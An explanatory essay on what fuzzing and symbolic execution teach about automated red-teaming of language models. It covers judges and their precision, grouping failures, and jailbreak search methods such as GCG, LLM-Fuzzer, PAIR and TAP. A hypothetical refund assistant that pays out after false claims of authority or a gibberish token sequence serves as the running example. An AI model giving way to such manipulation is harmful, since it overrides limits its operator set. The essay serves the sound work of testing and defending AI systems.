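# What fuzzing and symbolic execution teach about designing automated red-teaming of AI models

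## The two ways of testing software, and their counterparts for language models

Automated red-teaming uses programs, often other AI models, to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. The search is hard because a language model accepts almost any text, and the texts that cause trouble may be a tiny fraction that nobody has mapped. Software testers have long faced the same problem with ordinary programs, and they automate the search in two main ways. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated or altered inputs and checks for faults. Symbolic execution, which dates from the 1970s, runs the program with symbols in place of specific input values, collects the conditions for reaching each part of the code, and solves them to find an input that reaches it.

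*AI Red Teaming*, a paper from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats AI red-teaming as a branch of ordinary testing and evaluation, and urges evaluators to build on four decades of experience with software. How much of that experience applies to AI models depends on how fuzzing and symbolic execution work, and a ten-line program is enough to show the difference between them.

### One program, two searches

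The program sets the unit price for an order. Its two inputs, a quantity and a coupon code, are 32-bit whole numbers, so each can take any value from 0 to 4,294,967,295. For one coupon code, the program calls `abort` on line 8 and crashes.

```
 1  int unit_price(uint32_t quantity, uint32_t coupon)
 2  {
 3      int price = 20;
 4      if (quantity > 10)
 5          price = 18;
 6      uint32_t key = coupon + 3;
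 7      if (key == 90210)
 8          abort();
 9      return price;
10  }
```

The simplest kind of fuzzer picks both numbers at random, runs the program and records whether it crashed. Only one of the 2³² coupon codes triggers the crash, so each run has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of finding it. At 10,000 runs a second, the first crash takes five days on average. If a second 32-bit field also had to match, it would take about 58 million years. Practical fuzzers usually start from well-formed example inputs, called seeds, and mutate them by changing a few bytes at a time. Good seeds get a fuzzer past the early checks that reject malformed inputs, but they do little to help it find the coupon code that triggers the crash, because the program treats a nearly correct code exactly like any other wrong one.

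Symbolic execution takes the same program and never guesses. As Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe the bookkeeping, the engine keeps three things for each route through the code: the next statement, a table of what each variable currently equals, and a formula that lists everything the inputs must satisfy for the program to have come this way. That formula is the path condition. Call the quantity *q* and the coupon *c*. Line 3 puts price = 20 into the table. Line 4 can go either way, so the engine splits the run in two, adds *q* > 10 to one formula and *q* ≤ 10 to the other, and carries on with both. Line 6 records key = *c* + 3, and line 7 splits each run again. One of the four path conditions that result is

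*q* > 10 and *c* + 3 = 90210,

and it leads to the crash. The engine hands this to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. Back come *q* = 11 and *c* = 90207, almost at once. The example is a variation on one by Godefroid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, where the function adds 3 to its input and fails at 13, and the solver returns 10.

A solver can also report that no values satisfy the conditions, which is just as useful. The Fuzzing Book's *Symbolic Fuzzing* works through a function that sorts triangles by comparing their sides *a*, *b* and *c*. One of its six paths requires *a* = *b*, *a* = *c* and *b* ≠ *c*. The solver finds no solution, so no input can take that path. If a fuzzer ran for a year without taking it, the tester still wouldn't know whether some input could.

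Following every route at once takes a lot of computation, so many tools follow one real run at a time. This is called concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic". If the pricing program runs on *q* = 1 and *c* = 0, it doesn't crash, and the run produces two conditions, *q* ≤ 10 and *c* + 3 ≠ 90210. The engine reverses the last condition and solves to get the next input, *q* = 1, *c* = 90207. The real run shows which way each branch goes, so the engine needs the solver only to find an input that takes a new route. This helps because solving remains the main bottleneck of symbolic execution, according to Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*. Godefroid calls the version that starts from seed inputs "whitebox fuzzing", while Ognawala, Petrovska and Beckers (2017), in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing*,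 class it as symbolic execution. Their grouping is more useful because the method computes its inputs.

### Where the solver stalls

The evidence so far favors symbolic execution, but fuzzing does better on some of the small programs that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) built for *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*. Each program hides a fault behind one kind of obstacle. One program takes a single character and converts it to a number, so that the digit 0 becomes 94, the digit 1 becomes 95, and so on. It then halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this step until the number is 1. If that takes exactly 25 steps, the program reaches the fault.

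Five of the ten digits, 4 to 8, take exactly 25 steps, so a fuzzer that tries random digits needs two attempts on average. KLEE, Angr and Triton, the three symbolic execution tools in the test, failed on all five of the loop programs, even with the time limit raised to half an hour. They failed because of path explosion: every pass through the loop adds another condition on the input, and *n* conditions in a row can give up to 2ⁿ paths, or about 33 million for 25 steps. The test used the 2017 versions of the tools, but Bailey and Nicholas still listed path explosion among the core problems of the field eight years later.

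Hash functions cause a similar stall. SHA-1, a widely known one, puts its input through 80 rounds of bit-level scrambling, so that in practice the only way to learn the output is to compute it. Suppose line 7 of the pricing program crashed whenever the first byte of the coupon's SHA-1 hash was zero. About one coupon in 256 would qualify, and a fuzzer that tried 1,000 random coupons would miss the fault only 2 percent of the time. A solver would have to work backwards through 80 rounds, with little to go on but expensive guesses. TaintScope, a tool that Xu and colleagues describe, does not attempt this: it sets aside the inputs that feed a cryptographic function and searches for those by fuzzing. (A check for one exact hash value would defeat a fuzzer too.)

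How hard a fault is to find with a fuzzer depends mostly on the share of inputs that trigger it, however tangled the code leading to it. With a solver, that share hardly matters, and the difficulty comes from the conditions on the path to the fault.

### What code coverage counts

A tester who has found no bugs wants to know how much of the program the tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes taken, where every `if` has two. Path coverage is the share of complete routes taken from entry to exit. The pricing program has seven statements, four branch outcomes and four paths, and three tests are enough to give the measures different values.

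| Tests so far | Statements | Branch outcomes | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 12, *c* = 0 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| and *q* = 1, *c* = 0 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| and *q* = 12, *c* = 90207 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

After the third test, statement and branch coverage are both 100 percent, but the tests would still have missed a fault that occurs only when a small order is combined with the bad coupon. As Godefroid puts it, full statement coverage is necessary but not sufficient for finding every bug. By contrast, a tool that explores every path and checks each one for a particular fault has in effect proved the program free of that fault for inputs up to a given size. Real software has so many paths that the search is almost never complete.

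### Red-teaming, the judge and the levels of access

NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. People did most of this work by hand until *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to write test questions for another. The target model was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained to detect offensive text checked its replies, and the method found tens of thousands of offensive ones. By July 2026 OpenAI was using an internal system, GPT-Red, to red-team its own models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), the system sends a prompt, reads the response, adjusts and tries again.

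Both set-ups need a judge to decide which replies count as failures. The judge may be a classifier, a fixed rule, another language model or a person. Software testers call their version the oracle. A language model that writes and revises the test inputs is called an attacker model.

The searches a tester can run depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients (explained below). Grey-box access is more limited and typically gives output probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each next piece of text. With black-box access, the tester sees only the text of the replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise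 describes grey-box and white-box access as highly limited at present.

The boundaries between the access levels are not settled. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. They also differ on whether the scale should include permission to fine-tune the model. Anyone judging a red-teaming result should ask for a list of what the testers could read and change, because a label such as "grey-box" doesn't specify this precisely enough.

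### A refund assistant, and the analogy part by part

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant, built on a language model, that can pay out refunds but must not refund more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval. The assistant has two faults, one broad and one narrow. The broad fault is that it gives way to claims of authority. When a customer claims, for example, to be a regional director or to have had approval by telephone, it breaks the rule in about 1 attempt in 200. The narrow fault is that a rare sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model takes in text, disables the rule. The sequence looks like gibberish to a person. If it consists of three particular tokens in order, from a vocabulary of 100,000, a random triple has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of matching it. All of these numbers are made up.

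The narrow fault resembles the coupon code. The broad one resembles the loop program, because its causes are hard to locate among billions of weights but its effects are common enough that a little trial and error will find them.

Fuzzing has a close counterpart in language model testing. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) describes it for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Existing jailbreak templates serve as seeds, and rephrasing, shortening or expanding them is the mutation. The language model takes the place of the program, and the judge takes the place of the oracle. The closest counterpart to symbolic execution is gradient search, which uses the model's internals to work out which tokens to change, but this match is much looser.

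| Testing software | Testing a language model | The refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test | Target | The model with its instructions and its refund tool |
| Seed input | An existing prompt or template | A polite request for 150 dollars |
| Mutation | Rewording, shortening, expanding | Adding that a manager has already agreed |
| Oracle | Judge | A comparison of payments with approvals on file |
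| Record of which code ran | The reply and the judge's verdict | A refusal or a payment |
| Solving a path condition | Gradient search | Looking for tokens that make a payment more likely |
| Code coverage | Share of some list of behaviours, rules or neurons | Which kinds of excuse the tests have tried |

The parallel in the fifth row is imperfect. A software fuzzer can learn from a run that did not crash, because the run may have reached new code. On a well-defended model, most altered prompts draw the same refusal, which recreates the coupon problem. Xu, Roslan and colleagues point out that identical refusals give the search almost no basis for ranking one failed prompt above another.

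### Where the analogy gives out

Symbolic execution works by listing branches, and a language model has no useful branches to list. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a neural network in its basic form is a sequence of matrix multiplications with simple operations in between. The code does contain branches, but most depend on the size of the matrices, so very different inputs run the same lines and follow the same branches. *DeepXplore* (2017) measured this in image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors. Ten randomly picked inputs ran 100 percent of the Python code of every network but never activated more than 34 percent of the neurons, or more than 1.5 percent in the networks trained on the large ImageNet collection. These models were small by present standards, but the argument is about how networks compute, which does not change with size. A single polite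 greeting to the refund assistant would therefore run nearly all of its code without showing the tester anything about how it handles refunds.

One could treat each neuron as a branch. In some networks, every unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so it is either on or off. A tool called ReluPlex can prove certain properties of such networks by working through these states. Odena and Goodfellow judged that it takes too much computation for models of practical size. Path explosion suggests why, since a thousand such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Language models also use floating-point arithmetic throughout, which solvers handle badly. In tests by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, Angr handled two of five floating-point programs, and the other two tools handled none.

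A second difference is that a model's replies vary. The pricing program crashes every time it is given the coupon 90207, so that input alone demonstrates the bug, and a programmer can replay it until the bug is fixed. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and Odena and Goodfellow note that even the hardware can introduce small differences between runs. An input to the refund assistant therefore has a failure rate, which a single trial can't establish. A message that is refused once may still get a payout on another try, and one that gets a payout might succeed nine times in ten or once in 200.

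Repeating tests costs money. According to Godefroid, fuzzing depends on tests that take a few seconds at most and on resetting the application after each one. A model has to generate its whole reply before a judge can read it, and if an assistant has access to real orders, a refund paid in one test changes the account for the next. Testers who forget to restore the account may measure the effects of their earlier tests.

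Failures are also harder to detect in language models than in ordinary software. A crash is a built-in oracle, and software testers add runtime checkers to catch memory errors that don't crash the program. Most language model failures look like any other fluent reply. The refund assistant is easier to check in one respect, because the shop can compare payments with approvals, but that check would miss a written promise of 150 dollars that the assistant never pays. Ordinary software has silent failures too. When The Fuzzing Book's solver proposed a triangle whose sides were all zero, the function labelled it equilateral, and a person had to notice that something was missing. But software testing also turns up many crashes, while nearly all language model failures are silent.

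The biggest difference is between a gradient and a solver. The tester chooses a loss, a number that falls as the unwanted reply becomes more likely, and the gradient shows which small change to the current input would lower the loss fastest. Methods such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) use it to choose which tokens to swap. Tokens must be swapped whole, so the gradient only estimates the effect of a swap, and the search has to run the model on each promising one to check whether the loss falls.

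In the pricing program, whether a gradient search finds the fault depends on the loss. If the loss is the squared distance between `key` and 90210, it falls as *c* rises from 0, and following the slope leads to the fault. If the loss is instead 0 when the program crashes and 1 otherwise, the slope is zero almost everywhere and the gradient is no help, though the solver still returns 90207. A gradient search for the token sequence in the refund assistant faces something like the first loss if each correct token weakens the rule a little, and something like the second if the sequence works all at once or not at all. Nobody can tell in advance which it will be. A search can also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the loss worse, even though the fault lies elsewhere.

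A solver that finishes returns either an input or a proof that none exists. Gradient search can find an input but can't prove that none exists, so when a search against the refund assistant fails, the token sequence may still exist.

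## Deciding what counts as a failure, and which failures are the same

The pricing program crashes when it processes the bad coupon, and the operating system reports the crash even if nobody has worked out the correct price. Fuzzing became popular by finding faults of this kind. No person can read the output of 10,000 runs a second, so a fuzzer needs an automatic oracle that takes almost no time per run, such as a check for crashes.

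Many serious faults are silent, though. A program that writes one byte past the end of a block of memory may keep running with no visible error. *Hyperfuzzing* (2023) describes the simplest remedy, which is for the programmer to add `assert` statements that crash the program whenever it reaches a bad state. Sanitizers are similar checks that the compiler inserts throughout a program, usually when given one extra flag. The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, marks the bytes around each block of memory as off limits and stops the program if it touches them.

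Sanitizers can be wrong too. *SoK* (2018), a survey of these tools, found that AddressSanitizer misses some errors, and that users of the sanitizers for uninitialised memory and undefined behaviour often complain of false alarms. But a programmer can check any alarm against the line of code that triggered it. When the refund assistant breaks the approval rule, no compiler flag can make it crash, and there is no line of code to check.

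### Three partial oracles

Testers call the difficulty of judging outputs reliably the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes several ways around it that don't require knowing the right answer for every input.

An assertion states a condition that every output must meet. For the refund assistant, the condition might be that every payment above 100 dollars has an approval on file, which a script can check against the payment records after each conversation. An assistant that pays 75 dollars twice on the same order without approval would pass this check, so the condition should cover the total per order.

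Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that ought to agree. The shop could write a short program that reads the order and the approvals and computes the largest refund allowed, then compare that with what the assistant paid. It could also compare the new assistant with last month's. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two systems has a bug (Rigger and Su, 2022, *Intramorphic Testing*), but not which one. Agreement shows less, because two assistants built on the same language model may both believe the regional director.

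In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Here the tester asks for 150 dollars, then sends the same request with "I am the regional director" added. The payment should not change, whatever the right amount was. Since the claim works only about once in 200 attempts, a single pair of runs will nearly always give the same payment. The tester needs about 600 runs of the altered request for a 95 percent chance of seeing the claim work at least once. The comparison also misses any fault that affects both requests equally.

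Most red-teaming uses a language model as the judge. Mughal and Bilal point out that this describes how someone reaches a verdict but not why anyone should trust it. They suggest asking what one could cite if someone challenged the verdict. One could cite the refund policy and the payment log if the judge was given both, but only the judge's training if it just decided whether a reply looked unsafe. In their review of 83 studies of ordinary software, just over half of the oracles used no specification.

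### 312 flagged failures and 19 real ones

Unlike a shop, which can write its own refund policy, a tester of a general-purpose chatbot has to find a specification. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) presents LEST, a framework that bases its specification on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and safety tests.

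Software picked out the relevant sections of the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and split them into 178 candidate statements. Three researchers judged 56 of these to be real claims about the models, but only 29 of those could be tested by prompting. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that an outsider could not repeat.

The researchers then matched the testable claims to 97 harmful requests from the public benchmark SORRY-Bench and found at least one suitable request for 17 of the claims. They also considered whether refusal was the right thing to check for each claim. It was not for the claim that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", because a compliant reply would support it. Refusal was the right oracle for 11 claims, nine of which had a matching request.

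LEST altered the requests in seven ways. It swapped words for near-synonyms, inserted an adjective or adverb, deleted an adjective or adverb, changed first person to third, changed third person to first, paraphrased the whole request, or replaced one identity group with another. Automatic filters removed variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the original in meaning or too close to it in wording. After five 20-minute runs and a further selection, 1,836 variants remained. The fuzzer did not receive the targets' replies, so it could not use them to guide its search towards failures.

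Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original requests. Three judge models then voted on the replies to the variants, and the majority flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with the variant. The researchers read all 312. In 159 the variant no longer carried the harmful intent, and in 18 they could not agree whether it did. Of the remaining 135 cases, 19 were real failures, 22 were unclear or disputed, and in 94 the model had not really complied.

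The filters worked reasonably well overall, since 89 percent of a sample of 150 variants kept the harmful intent. Among the flagged cases, though, only 28 percent did. This is because the judges flag helpful answers, and a variant that has become harmless gets a helpful answer. Similarly, if a paraphraser changed a request for 150 dollars into one for 15, the assistant would correctly pay, and a judge looking for refusals that became payments would record a failure. The overall quality of the test inputs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of those that appear to fail.

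Repeating the tests didn't expose the problem either. Moshood and colleagues reran every flagged variant four times, and the judges classed about 80 percent of the new replies as compliance. Rerunning an input can confirm that a crash is real, but it can't confirm that a compliant reply is a failure, because a harmless question will also get a helpful answer every time.

The judges' precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, is 19 out of 312, or 6 percent. The judges flagged 9.1 percent of the variants whose originals the models had refused, but under 0.6 percent of those variants were confirmed failures. Counting every unclear or disputed case as real would give at most 59 failures, a precision of 19 percent. A campaign that reports 40 failures at 50 percent precision has therefore found slightly more real failures than one that reports 312 at 6 percent.

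The 19 failures contradicted six of the nine claims that the study could test, and nobody read the unflagged replies for failures the judges had missed, so these results don't show that the models are safe.

The 6 percent does not generalize to other campaigns, because a judge's precision falls as the target fails less often. Suppose a judge catches every real failure of the refund assistant and wrongly flags 2 percent of its correct replies. If the assistant fails once in 200 attempts, 10,000 attempts produce 50 real failures and 199 false alarms, for a precision of 20 percent. If the shop then cuts the failure rate to one in 2,000, the same number of attempts produces five real failures and about 200 false alarms, and precision drops to 2 percent.

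### How a search exploits a weak judge

Many attack methods go further than LEST and keep whichever attempt a judge scores highest. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and a search tries 10,000 variants of each request on a target that never misbehaves. Each request then has a more than 99.99 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so the search would appear to break the target on nearly every request.

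For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22 percent) were. They counted partial compliance and instructions that would not work as harmful, so a stricter definition would have given a lower figure. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts, had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. Human raters also did not find the replies consistently more harmful as the attacks went on.

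Adding judges is not a reliable defence. LEST already used a majority of three, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could be almost unanimous and still wrong. A held-out judge, one that the search never consults, is somewhat better because the search can't adapt to its quirks, but it can still share the other judges' blind spots. In the same study, a held-out judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the errors were independent, its accuracy should have stayed at its usual level, a little better than chance.

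Having people audit a random sample of the flagged cases is slower, but it measures the judge's precision directly. If six of 100 sampled cases are real failures, the precision is probably between about 2 and 13 percent. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that all 312 flagged cases shouldn't be reported as failures. Estimating how many failures the judge missed requires a second sample, taken from the replies it passed.

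Where the target can act, the best defence is to check what it did, because even a persuasive conversation can't alter the payment log. The check itself also needs testing. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds test tasks for AI agents, and accepts a task only if a reference solution passes its checker and an agent that does nothing fails. A separate review then looks for shortcuts, and it caught invalid tests that had passed those checks. The refund limit needs different controls, because an assistant that does nothing never overpays. The shop could script one dummy assistant that pays 150 dollars without approval, which must set off the alarm, and another that pays 150 dollars with approval, which must not.

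### Counting faults instead of failures

After removing the false alarms, the tester wants to know how many faults caused the remaining failures. Software testers usually start from the call stack, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. Many fuzzers compare the last few functions on the list, often three or five, and treat crashes that match as one bug.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees and colleagues, 2018) showed that this shortcut can count too many bugs or too few. *FirmReBugger* (2026) gives an example of each from the software built into devices. In one, a hardware signal arrived slightly later on the second run, so an extra function appeared on the stack and one bug looked like two. In the other, two overflows corrupted the same variable and looked like one bug. The crash may also happen far from its cause. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018)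 describes programs that damage memory in one place and crash only when unrelated code tries to use it.

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) ran four grouping methods on crashes from 14 programs with known bugs. The methods disagreed most on `xmllint`, an XML checker with eight known bugs.

| Method | What it compares | Groups found | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | Exact call stacks | 825 | 84% | 18% |
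| GPTrace | Meaning of call stacks and sanitizer reports | 22 | 83% | 74% |
| Igor | Simplified maps of the route through the code | 4 | 70% | 98% |
| DeFault | Blocks of code linked with crashing | 1 | 79% | 100% |

Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group. Inverse purity is the share that sit in the main group for their own bug. Putting every crash in its own group gives perfect purity, and putting them all together gives perfect inverse purity, so neither number means much without the other. DeFault's single group still scores 79 percent for purity, simply because one bug causes 79 percent of the crashes. (`xmllint` was an unusually hard case, and on most of the programs GPTrace came close to the true number.)

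A rough rule for deciding which failures are the same is good enough for some purposes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which scores language models on finding bugs, identifies a crash by its type and up to three function names. It states that this rule puts a stable label ahead of the root cause, and that one defect may be counted several times.

A failing prompt has no call stack, so the tester has to choose something else to compare. Suppose a campaign against the refund assistant ends with 300 prompts that each produced an unapproved payment of more than 100 dollars. The attacker model wrote 150 templates and filled each with two order numbers. In 120 of the templates, the customer claims authority, with eight different excuses among them. The other 30 contain the rare token sequence. So 240 prompts trigger the broad fault and 60 trigger the narrow one.

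| Rule for "the same failure" | Failure classes |
|---|---|
| Same wording, ignoring order numbers | 150 |
| Same excuse, with the token sequence as a ninth | 9 |
| Same underlying fault | 2 |
| Same outcome | 1 |

Clustering the replies would not help, since most of them probably say that the refund is on its way. Grouping the prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) could give almost any count between one and 150, depending on how close two prompts must be to share a class. Anyone who reports a number of failure classes should therefore choose the grouping rule before the search starts and state it in the report.

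A category such as "incomplete work" can also be too broad. Huang and colleagues grouped 1,244 agent failures by cause, which produced 536 descriptions of shared errors. Some agents that left work unfinished had planned an action without taking it, while others had stopped before delivering a file. To test a proposed cause, the researchers built at least three new tasks that kept the suspected trigger and changed everything else. If the same error recurred in at least two thirds of those tasks, they attributed it to the agent rather than the original task. For the refund assistant, a similar test could check whether a false claim of authority also gets a customer free shipping.

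### A test by repair

The most convincing evidence that failures share a fault is that one repair removes them all. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) turns this into a procedure for software. Proper fixes take time, so the tool makes crude ones automatically. For example, if a program crashes by using a null pointer, the tool inserts a line that exits safely whenever the pointer is null. It then groups together all the crashes that this fix stops. For 19 of 21 bugs, the crude fixes grouped the crashes exactly as the developers' own fixes did. One fuzzer had reported 1,037 duplicates as separate bugs, and the method cut these to two.

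A repair that is too broad ruins the test. As van Tonder and colleagues point out, a line that makes the program exit as soon as it starts would stop every crash and merge every bug into one. Similarly, if the payment tool blocked every unapproved refund above 100 dollars, all 300 prompts would stop working. The shop should certainly add this block, but it wouldn't show how many faults the assistant has. A filter that removes only the token sequence is more informative. If 60 prompts stop working and 240 don't, the assistant has at least two faults.

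Because the assistant's replies are random, it is harder to tell whether a repair has made a prompt stop working. A prompt that succeeds once in 200 attempts will usually fail on the next try even without a repair. Running each of the 240 authority prompts 50 times gives 12,000 attempts, which should produce about 60 payouts at that rate. If there are none after a repair, the repair has almost certainly had an effect. The tester should also send ordinary refund requests, because an assistant that now refuses everybody would also produce no payouts.

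Repairs inside language models suggest that failures which look unrelated may have a common cause. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) derived a pattern of internal activity from one type of jailbreak and subtracted it while the model processed other types. This often restored refusals, even when the pattern came from the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text, and found that a repair based on one category of harm substantially reduced successful attacks in four others. The categories may share a weakness, or the repairs may be as blunt as the early exit. In either case, the refund assistant's two faults aren't necessarily separate just because one set of prompts is readable and the other is not.

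*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. This definition suits developers who want to know what work remains, and it makes clear what "new" means in statistical estimates of undiscovered failures. It also makes the count depend on which fixes the developer chooses. If the shop filtered out the token sequence, it would still record its first authority failure as new, but if it put the limit in the payment tool, it would record neither as new.

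## Searching from outside: mutation, attacker models and learned attackers

Once testers have a judge and a rule for grouping failures, they need inputs worth judging. Most automated red-teaming tools search for these from outside the model, by sending a message, reading the reply and using the result to choose the next message. Modern fuzzers run a similar loop on ordinary software, but they also record which code each run reached, which the red-teaming tools can't do from outside the model.

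### What a fuzzer keeps

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, is the fuzzer that most later ones build on. When a programmer compiles a program for AFL, the compiler adds a few instructions at each branch. They record which block of code ran after which, and roughly how often. AFL then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a seed from a queue, which at first holds the tester's example inputs.
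2. Decide how many variants of the seed to make.
3. Make each variant by flipping bits, adding small numbers, deleting or inserting blocks of data, or splicing two inputs together.
4. Run the program on the variant.
5. Save the variant as a finding if the program crashes. If it doesn't crash but does something new, add it to the queue. Otherwise, throw it away.

"Something new" means a jump between two blocks that no earlier input caused, or a clear change in how often a jump happens. Running a loop twice instead of once counts as new, but running it 48 times instead of 47 does not.

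The fifth step matters most, because it lets harmless inputs stay in the queue. *Technical Details*, the design notes that AFL++ inherited from its predecessor AFL, explains that new finds join older ones without automatically replacing them, so the queue can hold inputs that explore incompatible features of a file format. The notes report that in a test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files, AFL reached 2,597 distinct jumps from a single dummy text file, while blind fuzzing reached 265 from the same file in a comparable number of runs. They also report that evolving a single test case towards higher coverage, as some older fuzzers did, had no substantial advantage over blind fuzzing.

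Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury's *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* illustrates the value of the queue with a program that crashes only on the word "bad!". Four characters take up 32 bits, so a random guess has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right, the same as for the coupon code in the pricing program. But this program checks one character at a time. If each mutation replaces one randomly chosen character with a random one, about one variant in 1,024 of an arbitrary word starts with "b". That variant doesn't crash the program, but it reaches a new line of code, so the fuzzer adds it to the queue. About one in 1,024 of its variants then starts with "ba", and so on, so all four stages take about 4,000 runs. The queue doesn't help with the pricing program because that program compares the whole coupon at once, so no wrong coupon reaches new code.

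The figure of 4,000 assumes that the fuzzer moves on as soon as it finds the next character. AFL makes roughly the same number of variants each time it picks a seed. At 65,536 per seed, it would need about 262,000 runs to find "bad!". AFLFast, which Böhme and colleagues built in 2016, starts with a few variants and makes more each time it returns to a seed. Its formula for the number of variants is

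min( (α / β) · 2ˢ / *f*, *M* ).

Here *s* is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, and *f* is the number of inputs so far that have taken the same path through the code as the seed. α is AFL's own rating of the seed, β is a constant that keeps the early numbers small, and *M* is an upper limit.

Dividing by *f* moves effort towards rarely used paths, which is worthwhile because most inputs follow the same few paths. After AFL had run on one program for ten minutes, 30 percent of the paths had been taken by only one input each, while 10 percent had been taken by between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each. The heavily used paths are often the ones that reject malformed files. On a set of standard programming tools, AFLFast found six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed in eight 24-hour runs. These formulas are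 called power schedules, and AFL++ has since adopted some based on AFLFast.

*Registered Report* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of AFL to see how much novelty matters. One kept inputs that did something new, one kept only inputs that improved a coverage score, and one did both. Each ran for 23 hours on 25 programs with known bugs, with 20 repetitions. The normalised scores for bugs found were 83.3 for novelty, 70.2 for the coverage score and 83.1 for the combination. The coverage score alone was still best on four programs, including the PHP interpreter, where the bugs seemed to lie in code that the starting inputs already reached. In such cases, exploring new code is a poor use of time.

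### Four searches for language models

Each of the following methods steers by something other than code coverage.

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), also known as GPTFuzzer, copies AFL most closely. It starts with 77 jailbreak templates written by people, each with a gap for a harmful question. In every round, the program picks a template and has a language model write a new one in the same style, merge it with another, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase it. The program then inserts a question, sends the result to the target and has a small classifier judge the reply. If the reply is harmful, the program adds the new template to the pool.

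Yu and colleagues state that LLM-Fuzzer has no code coverage to guide it, which changes the fifth step of the loop. AFL's queue consists mostly of inputs that did not crash anything, but LLM-Fuzzer discards every template that fails, however close it came. A run aimed at one question also stops at the first success, so unless templates carry over from other questions, the pool never grows and the fuzzer keeps altering the original 77 templates. It still needed only about 225 queries per success on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 345 on Llama 2, both now old models. Testing each template on 100 questions separates templates more finely, since one that works on three questions scores higher than one that works on none, but each step then takes 100 queries.

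PAIR replaces blind mutation with an attacker model that uses the target's replies to revise its prompts. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) give this model a goal and one of three approaches: logical argument, appeal to authority or role-play. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. After a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, reply and verdict, assesses what to improve and tries again. Because the verdict is only yes or no, most of the guidance has to come from the reply, and a bare refusal provides almost none. If the refund assistant explains that payments above 100 dollars need a manager's approval, the attacker model can fake that approval in its next prompt.

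By default, PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, at most 90 queries in all, and stops at the first success. The conversations have no shared queue, so nothing learned in one reaches the others, and all 30 could open with the same excuse. The judge can also mislead the attacker model by marking a working prompt as a failure. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that raised few false alarms, but in their test it missed 47 percent of the replies that most human annotators had called jailbreaks.

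*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which adds something like a queue. The attacker model writes several variants of each current prompt. An evaluator model drops the unpromising ones before they reach the target, then scores the target's replies to the rest. If none succeeds, the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. PAIR is roughly a single branch of this tree, without the pruning.

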